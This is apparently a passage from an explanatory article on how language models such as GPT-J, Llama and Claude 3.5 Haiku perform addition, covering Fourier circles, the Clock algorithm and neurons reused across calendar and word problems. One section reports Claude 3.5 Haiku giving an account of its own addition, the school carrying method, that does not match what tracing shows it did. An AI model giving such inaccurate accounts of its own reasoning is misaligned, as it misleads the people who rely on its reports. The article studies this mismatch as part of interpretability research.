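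This doesn't rule out a less direct form of memorization, because one neuron can help with many sums and each sum can use many neurons. Seventeen neurons that could only be on or off would have 131,072 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 90,601 additions its own. Later layers could then attach a memorized answer to each pattern. Each of the 3,200 neurons also has a key and a value that are thousands of numbers long, so training can adjust well over ten million numbers in these neurons alone. The figure of 3,200 also depends on how many neurons the researchers chose to keep.

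The neurons' response patterns are better evidence against a lookup table. A lookup table would store 100 + 60 and 83 + 77 as separate entries, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 responds to both and to thousands of other sums. Nikankin and colleagues still describe each rule as memorized, but in their account the rules are general patterns whose combinations cover far more sums than the model could have stored one by one.

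### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, answers "36+59=" in a single pass. The model appears to combine the sum's rough size with its exact last digit. The researchers found that it had neither memorized the answer nor followed the method taught in school.

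The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers instead of studying neurons directly. It has 30 million units, called features, and only about 235 are active on an average token. This sparsity makes it easier to see what each feature responds to and which other features it influences. To interpret the addition features, the researchers recorded how active each one was on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

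They found two main paths that work in parallel:

- On the path for rough size, features for the approximate values of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. That feature activates another for sums near 92.
- On the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two numbers with those endings. That feature activates another for sums ending in 5.

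Both paths then feed into features for sums ending in 95 and into the answer itself. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, for example, only 95 fits both descriptions. The researchers also found a path of intermediate precision, so the division into two paths is a simplification.

The features in the middle of each path act as small lookup tables. The one for 6 and 9 corresponds to a single entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorize. The researchers explain that the model needs this step before it can represent a property of the sum, because a simple neuron or feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. If a feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, though neither equals 5. Those two sums use the same four inputs, so their totals can't both be low. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs other features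 to combine the two numbers first, so the order of the steps matters within each path.

Reversing the activity of the model's last-digit features for either number weakened the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the paths are largely separate until they meet.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98. When they suppressed the one for the final 9, it answered 91. Both wrong answers were close to 95, as we would expect if the rough-size path was still working. The interventions therefore support the separation of the paths better than they support any exact account of how the model calculates the last digit. Adding 9 to 9 and keeping the tens digit could explain the 98, but adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92, not 91.

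The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text with no written addition problem. In one table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict when an observation would end. The observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. The feature was also active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. The model evidently uses the feature to calculate the year.

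The result can also be an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for adding 4 and 5 still push the model towards answering 9, but features that detect a longer expression help pass the 9 on to the multiplication, and the model correctly answers 27.

### The model's explanation of its answer

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, the researchers asked how it had got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the carrying method it had described.

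Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of producing answers in a single pass. Training could improve either ability without connecting it to the other. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes that models' explanations sometimes systematically omit the factors that determined their answers, and examines whether training can teach models to describe their internal processes accurately.

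The mismatch is a reason not to use a model's explanation as evidence of how it adds. It doesn't show that the addition itself is defective, because the answer was correct and the two paths would have produced it whether or not the model could describe them. The explanation is also sound arithmetic, though it is a false account of how the model got this answer.

One example also doesn't rule out every form of carrying inside the model. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools themselves may produce some of what it finds. The interventions show that the two paths matter, but not that nothing else contributes. The finding also applies only to single-pass answers. If the model wrote out the column addition before answering, it could use each written digit in the next step, and the same explanation might then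 be accurate.

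## Numbers on circles and addition as rotation

The case for a unified algorithm starts from how models represent numbers. Some researchers compared the internal vectors for all the numbers at once, rather than examining which sums activate a particular neuron. They found that models place each number on several circles, and that a model could use these circles to add any two numbers with the same steps.

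A Fourier feature represents a number as a position on a circle, and the position repeats every T numbers, where T is the period. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 8, 68 and 158 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. On a circle with period 2, the position shows only whether the number is even or odd. Long periods carry rough information about size, which short periods lack.

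### Fourier features in GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They applied the logit lens to every layer to track how the model reached its answer. Between layers 20 and 30, its top prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers favoured numbers near 108. Some layers also favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. Layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers.

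Any pattern of logits across the numbers is a sum of waves with different periods, and Fourier analysis finds how strong each wave is. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the sum of just the five strongest waves of any period was highest at 108, the correct answer.

The researchers then filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Removing the waves longer than about 10 reduced accuracy to 5.9%, and removing the shorter ones reduced it to 27.1%. When they removed the long waves from the MLP layers alone, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. When they removed the short waves from the attention layers alone, the errors were smaller than 6. GPT-2-XL therefore combines a rough estimate of the answer's size with exact remainders, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for 36 + 59.

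The circles come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no Fourier features, reached only 94.4% accuracy and was often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 54% from scratch. When the smaller model was given the pretrained model's number embeddings (the vectors that represent number tokens at the input), it reached 100% in all five attempts, even though everything else started from random values.

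### Numbers on a helix

GPT-2-XL had special training in addition, so it might have learned a method that models without that training don't use. In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark described a similar representation in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction in each prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

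They examined GPT-J's vectors for single numbers after the first layer and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also found that the direction along which the vectors for 0 to 99 differ most is close to a straight number line. The pattern breaks at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. To describe both the waves and the line, they modelled the vector for a number *a* as

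helix(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

The list in brackets has nine entries: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four circles. The matrix C turns these nine values into a vector of the model's full length, 4,096 in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose C to fit the model's actual vectors as closely as possible. A single circle combined with a straight line traces a helix, like a coiled spring, and they also call the four-circle version a helix.

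The period of 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base 10. The evidence for a period of 2 depends on the range of numbers analyzed, since the wave shows up clearly in the numbers from 0 to 359 but not in those from 0 to 360. A test was therefore needed to check whether the model actually uses the chosen periods.

For that test the researchers used activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix formula's version of the original number's vector, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the complete original vector and a version that kept only its top nine principal components, the directions that capture the most variation among the vectors. The nine-component version is as compact as the helix but doesn't assume circles. The table gives the largest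 rise at any layer for addition and five other tasks.

| Problem | Complete vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| remainder of a on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the complete vector. The circles without the line have nearly as large an effect (6.83), while a polynomial with nine terms has a much smaller one (3.09). Removing the helix from the model's vectors damages addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely. But the helix does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the small equation, so GPT-J's vectors probably contain other information about numbers that these tasks need.

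A formula with enough free parameters can fit almost anything, so the researchers also fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order. Patching with the shuffled helix had no useful effect. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without using any number that ends in 3, and the missing numbers still fell roughly in their proper places. For instance, 93 lay between 89 and 95.

### How rotation adds two numbers

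To add numbers on a circle, we convert each one to an angle and add the angles. For example, we can find the last digit of 27 + 48 on a circle with period 10, where each step of one is a turn of 36 degrees and ten steps lead back to the start. The number 27 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees, and 48 is at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the sum ends in 5.

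On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees. The number 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 48 is at 172.8 degrees. These angles add up to 270 degrees, which is the position of 75. As with residues, no carry is needed between the two circles.

A model doesn't store the angles themselves, however. It stores a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the cosine of a sum isn't the sum of the cosines. The correct rules are

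cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On the circle with period 10, 27 has a cosine of −0.309 and a sine of −0.951, while 48 has a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of −0.951. The first rule gives a cosine of −0.095 − 0.905 = −1 for the sum, and the second gives a sine of −0.294 + 0.294 = 0. This is the point at 180 degrees, the position of 5.

These rules require the model to multiply information about one number by information about the other. Attention heads can bring both numbers to the equals sign, but adding their vectors there doesn't produce the products. This is a good reason to expect the MLP layers to do most of the computation, since their neurons apply a nonlinear function to their inputs. The straight-line part of the helix is easier because it only requires adding 27 and 48 to get 75.

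Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks that learned to add numbers with wraparound, as on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how one such network rotates points on several circles at once.

The different periods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose that each circle adds the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the true sum to the candidate's logit, as in the formula that McCracken and colleagues used. For 27 + 48, some of the totals would be:

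| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 74 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 70 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 175 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers 74 and 75 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, which makes them hard to distinguish, but they are at opposite points on the circle with period 2. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, tentatively gives the same reason for why a model would keep small circles when a large one could in principle hold every number up to 100.

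The Chinese remainder theorem doesn't help here, because the periods 2, 5 and 10 all divide 100. The three small circles together give only the last digit, and even with all four circles the model can't distinguish 75 from 175. To do that, it needs the linear part of the helix or some other information about size.

In the table, a candidate that is 10 too high or too low scores only 0.19 points below the right answer, so a small inaccuracy could put it ahead. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, 45.7% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues had earlier found that 93% of GPT-J's errors with larger numbers were multiples of 10. An algorithm that runs on slightly imprecise values would therefore explain both GPT-J's successes and its most common errors.

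Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because adding lengths on a line, though simpler, would require extreme precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, and it matched them very closely (R² = 0.997). But when they added numbers by adding positions along this line and choosing the nearest number, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

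### The four steps in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that it adds in four steps:

1. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions in the prompt.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position.
3. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from a few attention heads.
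4. The MLP layers from 19 to 27, again with a few heads, use the new helix to raise the logit of the answer.

The patching results above support the first step. For the second, the researchers ranked all 448 attention heads by their effect on the answer. Patching the top 20 together had 84% of the effect of patching every head. Eleven of these mainly copy the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. Five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, take the helix for the sum from earlier MLP layers and pass it to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both and may help form the sum.

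The evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from the vectors at the last position. At some layers, the nine-part helix for *a* + *b* restored the right answer better than 27 principal components did. From layer 14 to layer 18, the MLP outputs resemble this helix more and more closely, and they affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the resemblance weakens and more of each MLP layer's effect goes directly to the logits. We would expect this pattern if the earlier layers built the sum and the later ones turned it into a token.

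Like Nikankin and colleagues, the researchers found that the model relies mostly on a small fraction of its neurons for addition. When they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed the others at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall regularly with *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To check this description, they fitted each neuron's input with a formula that combines waves of the four periods with straight-line terms in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. They then replaced the real inputs with the formula's predictions, again with the rest of the neurons fixed at their averages. The neurons performed roughly 75% as well as they did with their real inputs. The formula has only 27 adjustable values per neuron to account for 10,000 sums, so the result is good evidence that regular waves capture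 most of what these neurons respond to. The shortfall could come from small errors in the fit or from patterns of another kind.

The four steps are the same for every pair of numbers and would produce the right answer if the model carried them out precisely, so they would count as a unified algorithm.

### The missing step

The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that helices for *a* and *b* reach layers 14 to 18 and that a helix for *a* + *b* comes out, but they could not isolate the calculation that produces it. They suspect that GPT-J uses the rules for cosines and sines given above. Their formula for the neurons doesn't settle this because it includes *a* + *b* as a variable, so it can describe a neuron that responds to the sum without explaining how the model computed the sum.

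Small networks trained on addition with wraparound sometimes get from the same circles to the same answer in other ways. Feucht and colleagues later came closer to explaining how Llama-3.1-8B forms the sum. They traced this step, one period at a time, to a small group of neurons in layer 18, and suggest that Llama's ability to multiply two inputs within one neuron helps these neurons do it.

Of the three models Kantamneni and Tegmark tested, Llama fitted their account least well. Its vectors for single numbers form a helix that affects the answer, but the helix for *a* + *b* explains the vector at the last position much less well than in GPT-J or Pythia. They concentrated on GPT-J because its MLP layers are simpler, and they think Llama's multiplying neurons may make a different method more likely. They also noticed that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama-3-8B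 look unlike any in GPT-J. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore strongest in GPT-J, which gets about one sum in five wrong. Llama, the most accurate of the three, probably also does something else.

Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm could be one method among several. In a shorter account of the work, they say models likely use several algorithms coupled together. A model that splits numbers into digits must also have some way of combining the digits, which they don't cover.

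### Why so many models develop the same circles

Circular representations of numbers are very common. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found equivalent and largely interchangeable wave patterns in different families of models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes a method that uses these waves to identify numbers from their embeddings almost perfectly in several models, but OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern.

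Peaks at the same periods don't show that all these models have learned the same arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution*, by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system examined, from large language models to simple word embeddings that can't do arithmetic. The group includes all four researchers behind the GPT-2-XL study. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in a body of text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

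A peak at period 10 shows that the average vector differs from one last digit to another. It doesn't show that the model can tell the last digit of a particular number. To demonstrate this, Fu and colleagues consider an artificial representation that gives each number a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (the rest of n)

For 158, the last digit is 8 and the rest is 15. With A = 5 and B = 0.03, every number below 1,000 that ends in 8 has a value between 40 and 43, and every number that ends in 9 has one between 45 and 48, so the last digit is easy to read off. With A = 5 and B = 31, 158 has the value 505, 160 has 496 and 161 has 501, so numbers with different last digits are mixed together. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases, but a linear classifier can identify the last digit almost perfectly in the first and only about 11% of the time in the second, when guessing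 would give 10%.

The same thing happens in real networks. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of around 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear classifier could recover remainders from the number embeddings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for the last digit on a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-J and Llama. It did no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type, even though the LSTM had the higher peak at period 10.

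The transformer learned usable last digits from the way numbers appear in text. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, drawn so that common numbers stayed common, the peaks remained but the score fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score fell to 29. When they left the text alone but prevented the model from relating any number to another, the score was 45. So both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby help. The type of network and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters in training, also matter.

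Accuracy on remainders from division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed close to chance in all these experiments. If larger models have similar embeddings, neurons that respond to multiples of 7 or 13 must rely on layers after the embedding to compute those remainders.

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce the circles, but only with some kinds of problem. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three. If the blocks being added are 700 and 600, the model must write 300 and carry 1, so it has to compute the remainder after dividing by 1,000. These models developed clear circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Models trained on sums that fit in a single token never have to compute a remainder, and their representations varied with the optimizer and the random starting point. The circles in GPT-J and Llama are therefore more likely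 to come from ordinary text than from practice on short sums.

These results weaken any argument that infers a method of calculation from a wave pattern alone. They weaken the evidence from GPT-J much less, because Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the helix and observed the effect on the answer. But finding this effect in one model doesn't establish it in every other model with similar circles.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google. In each model, they looked for a small set of directions in the internal vectors that controls the answer, meaning that swapping two prompts' values along these directions also swaps their answers. In Llama, swapping along just the 11 directions closest to the Fourier features produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the closest 11 produced about 23%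 and the other 11 about 7%, and the full effect required both groups.

They also tried to change the answer by moving a number around its circles. This made the intended number the model's top prediction in 52% of attempts in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance. Gemma's vectors also show the circles, so something else must explain the failure. Part of the difference may come from Gemma writing its answers one digit at a time, but the comparison doesn't show how much.

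## The same adding neurons reused across tasks and formats

Most of the experiments so far used bare arithmetic prompts such as 226 − 68. A mechanism that works only on such prompts might be specific to that format, but if the model also uses it for calendar questions and word problems, it is more plausibly a general ability to add. Two studies from 2026 looked for this kind of reuse in Llama models. Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about months, weekdays and hours, while Naganna and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller models the same problems in symbols, Python code and words.

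### Calendar questions as sums

A model asked which month comes six months after August could have memorized the answer, since there are only 144 such questions with offsets of up to twelve months. It could also compute the answer. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months in a ring, with December next to January, so moving six steps around the ring from August would lead to February.

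Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, all in a single forward pass.

The model's errors already count against the idea of a twelve-month ring. The model is always right when the sum stays within the year, as in three months after June, but only 55% of the time when the sum goes past December. On a ring, the step from December to January is like any other, so crossing it should make no difference. The researchers could find the ring of months in the vector for the starting month. But at the last position, where the model produces its answer, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared.

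### Swapping parts of two questions

To find where the model combines the month with the offset, the researchers used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. In this method, researchers first state what a part of the model's activity represents, then predict the answer the model should give when they swap that activity between two prompts.

For example, one question asks which month is six months after October (April), and another asks which is two months after April (June). If part of the model's activity represents the starting month, copying it from the October question into the April question should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. December is not the answer to either original question, so this test is more demanding than one that only restores a known answer.

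The researchers trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the model's vectors for which such swaps work, then tested them on 512 new pairs of prompts. For problems about months, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer 93.4% of the time, and swapping the offset did so 97.5% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but the researchers could now swap the result. The MLP in layer 18 therefore appears to combine the two inputs. Weekdays, hours and plain addition showed the same change at the same layer. In plain addition, however, the two numbers were harder to separate, and swapping one of them worked only about 62% to 64% of the time.

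A search for directions with a desired effect might find some that the model doesn't normally use to produce that effect. The next experiment is less open to this objection, because it moved activity between tasks, which the researchers had not trained the directions to do.

Moving the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, whatever the question was. Across sums of up to 24, this intervention produced the matching month about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. It also worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

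In the other direction, they moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14. This worked for more than 60% of the month questions, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never made the model answer with a month. The activity also differed between sums that correspond to the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September. At this stage, then, the model represents a number rather than a month.

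The answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, are consistent with the model representing numbers as positions on circles, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The weekday results are harder to interpret. Moving a weekday result into a sum gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In another experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

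### Right sums behind wrong months

The same method shows what the model had computed when it got a month wrong. The model was wrong about which month comes twenty months after October. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting the 24 months in two years leaves 6. But when the researchers moved the model's activity from this question into a plain sum, it answered 30.

The correct sum appeared in 63% of these interventions on month questions that the model answered incorrectly. That is close to the rate for all month questions, so the addition seems to have gone about as well on these questions as on the others. Many of the errors must have come later, when the model converted the sum to a month.

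The conversion becomes less reliable as the sum grows. The model correctly answers all questions with sums up to 12, 68% with sums in the second year and 31% with sums in the third. It also doesn't seem to have a general ability to find remainders that it could apply here. When the researchers asked it directly for the remainder when a sum is divided by 7, 12 or 24, it did worse than on calendar questions in the same range. They did not work out how the model performs the conversion.

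### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

The researchers searched layer 18 for the neurons responsible for the addition, selecting those whose value vectors point largely along the directions that carry the result. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. They repeated the search for each calendar task and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

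The researchers then set these 28 neurons to zero, or kept them and set all the others in the layer's MLP to zero. They also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activity. In each case, they left the rest of the model intact. The table gives the share of correct answers for plain addition of numbers from 1 to 100 and for calendar questions with offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed | Guessing |
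|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |

For addition, removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while keeping only these neurons in the layer left it at 86%. Since 24% is still far above chance, other neurons or layers must also contribute. With only the 28 kept, most of the new errors involved two large numbers. The researchers chose the cut-off for including neurons by eye and suspect it excluded some with long periods, which help with large numbers.

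The results also varied with the wording. One question gave the number of months until a birthday and asked which month it falls in. Keeping only the 28 neurons left accuracy unchanged at about 51%, and removing them reduced it to 34%. On a question about the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39% to 20% when only the 28 neurons were kept, and to 23% when they were removed. The 28 neurons mattered for both questions, but the model also needed other neurons in the layer for the flight question.

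### How the neurons add

The 28 neurons fall into six groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Each group writes its output to the Fourier feature with the same period, so the addition happens separately on each circle. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, so the groups with periods 5, 10 and 20 should all output position 2 on their circles, and the group with period 2 should output position 0.

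It takes a group of neurons to compute this position. Each neuron contributes an arrow whose length depends on its activity, and the arrows add up to one that points roughly to the right place. Reversing the neurons' signs does more damage than removing them because the reversed arrows point to the opposite side of the circle, so the group supports a wrong answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in GPT-J that requires products of information about the two numbers. Llama's neurons can supply such products because each neuron multiplies two matches together. In one neuron with period 5, the first match responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5 and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so their product depends on both inputs. For the hours questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two matches in this way. In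 plain addition, though, both matches in every neuron respond to both numbers, so the explanation is less clear for the task the researchers started with.

The group with period 2 consists of two parity neurons, which respond to whether the sum is odd or even. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the model's vector in opposite directions. Removing only these two neurons moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. If the sum is 14, for instance, probability moves from February to January and March, as we would expect if the smallest circle separates neighbouring numbers.

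The researchers also changed the model's answers by moving the sum around its circles. They found the circles using only plain addition, then adjusted them in calendar questions. When the question asks which month is four months after March, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, it largely failed when the question was three months after January, though it worked for most targets when the question was seven months after January. For this reason, Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the account compelling but incomplete. Later layers evidently respond to the circles as expected, but when the circles are their natural size, other information must also affect the answer.

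These results come from one model and from questions that count forwards. The researchers did not test questions such as which month is four months before July, or how many months separate July and September.

### The same problem in symbols, code and words

In word problems, the model must also work out which operation to use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced this in a version of Llama-3 8B. Information about the operation reaches the last position around layers 13 and 14, the numbers arrive around layers 15 and 16, and the MLP in layer 18 has the largest effect on the calculation. When they copied the activity at the earlier stage from a problem about x − y into a problem about 5 + 3, the model answered 2 instead of 8. This independent study also points to layer 18 and suggests that the model chooses an operation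 before it calculates.

Naganna and colleagues asked whether the same neurons do the calculation in every format. For each operation and format, they ranked the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards by their effect on the answer and kept the top 200 in each layer. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were selected in all three formats, whereas three random selections of the same size would be expected to share fewer than one.

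Performance in all three formats fell quickly when the researchers removed the shared neurons, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. When they instead kept a larger set of shared neurons and fixed all the other MLP neurons in these layers at their average values, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness. They left attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the experiment covers only the last part of the process.

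The neurons' labels were less stable than their importance. The researchers grouped the heuristic types into families by what they apply to, so "range of the result" and "range of one of the numbers" are different families. A neuron can belong to several. The table compares the families assigned to the same neuron in different formats. Overlap is the number of families that two formats share, divided by the number that appear in either.

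| Operation | Same families in all three formats | Expected by chance | Average overlap between two formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.83 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.67 |

Exact matches average 30.6%, as noted earlier, while the overlap averages 0.75. Both figures can hold because a neuron with three families in one format and two of the same three in another has an overlap of 0.67 but no exact match. Some overlap would occur by chance, since certain families are very common. For multiplication, the overlap is 0.76, but shuffling the labels among the neurons still gives 0.57, so the overlap is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems.

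### What a repaired answer shows

The model sometimes solves a problem in one format but fails on the same problem in another. Naganna and colleagues ran both versions and copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. When they copied about 50 neurons per layer from code or word problems into symbolic problems, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, while copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

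The researchers conclude that the model has one arithmetic circuit for all three formats, and that it fails when this circuit is in the wrong state. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem, because the copied activity may already contain the answer. Suppose the model answers 226 + 68 correctly in code but not in symbols. If some of the shared neurons raise the logit of 294 at the end of the successful run, copying their activity into the failed run will raise it there too. The failed run could then give the right answer without doing the addition.

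Activity copied from the last position in later layers could carry a finished sum. In all three formats, a linear probe could identify the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, and 13 of the 16 layers from which the researchers copied activity are layer 19 or later. Yan (2026) also found that in three-digit addition, the last position controls Llama-3-8B's answer almost completely after about layer 17.

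Naganna and colleagues also included a control that copies activity from the same operation on a different pair of numbers. For example, they might copy activity from 120 + 16 into the failed run of 226 + 68. If this repaired the answer as often as the matching pair did, the neurons would be carrying something general, such as a signal to add. If it didn't, that explanation would be wrong, but the matching pair's repair could still come from a copied answer, since copying 136 wouldn't help with 226 + 68. The control can therefore show that the copied activity is specific to the numbers, but not whether it is an intermediate step or the final result. Copying only from layers 16 to 18, before the answer is easy to read, would test this better.

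Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, similarly distinguishes copying a successful run's state from transferring an operation. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, Shan took the difference between the model's activity when finding the number before 3 and when finding the number after 3. Adding this difference to a question about the letter after i moved the model's answer from j towards h. Neither number question has h as its answer, so a copied answer can't explain the effect. But only one of the 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed both rounds of testing, partly because the model did many of the tasks too poorly to qualify. Transferring an operation therefore seems much harder to demonstrate than repairing an answer.

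The removal experiments avoid the problem of copied answers because they add nothing to the run. But a late neuron that promotes 294 should matter whenever the answer is 294, even if the model only has to repeat that number from the prompt, so some of the shared neurons may help to write numbers rather than calculate them. The calendar experiments give better evidence of shared calculation because they identify a layer where the model combines inputs that were separate until then.

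### Reuse and competence

If a model uses the same neurons to add numbers, months and hours, its successes at these tasks have a common cause. This is better evidence that it can add than correct answers alone, because a model could also get those answers by learning each task separately. In that case, we could infer little about the other tasks from its success at one.

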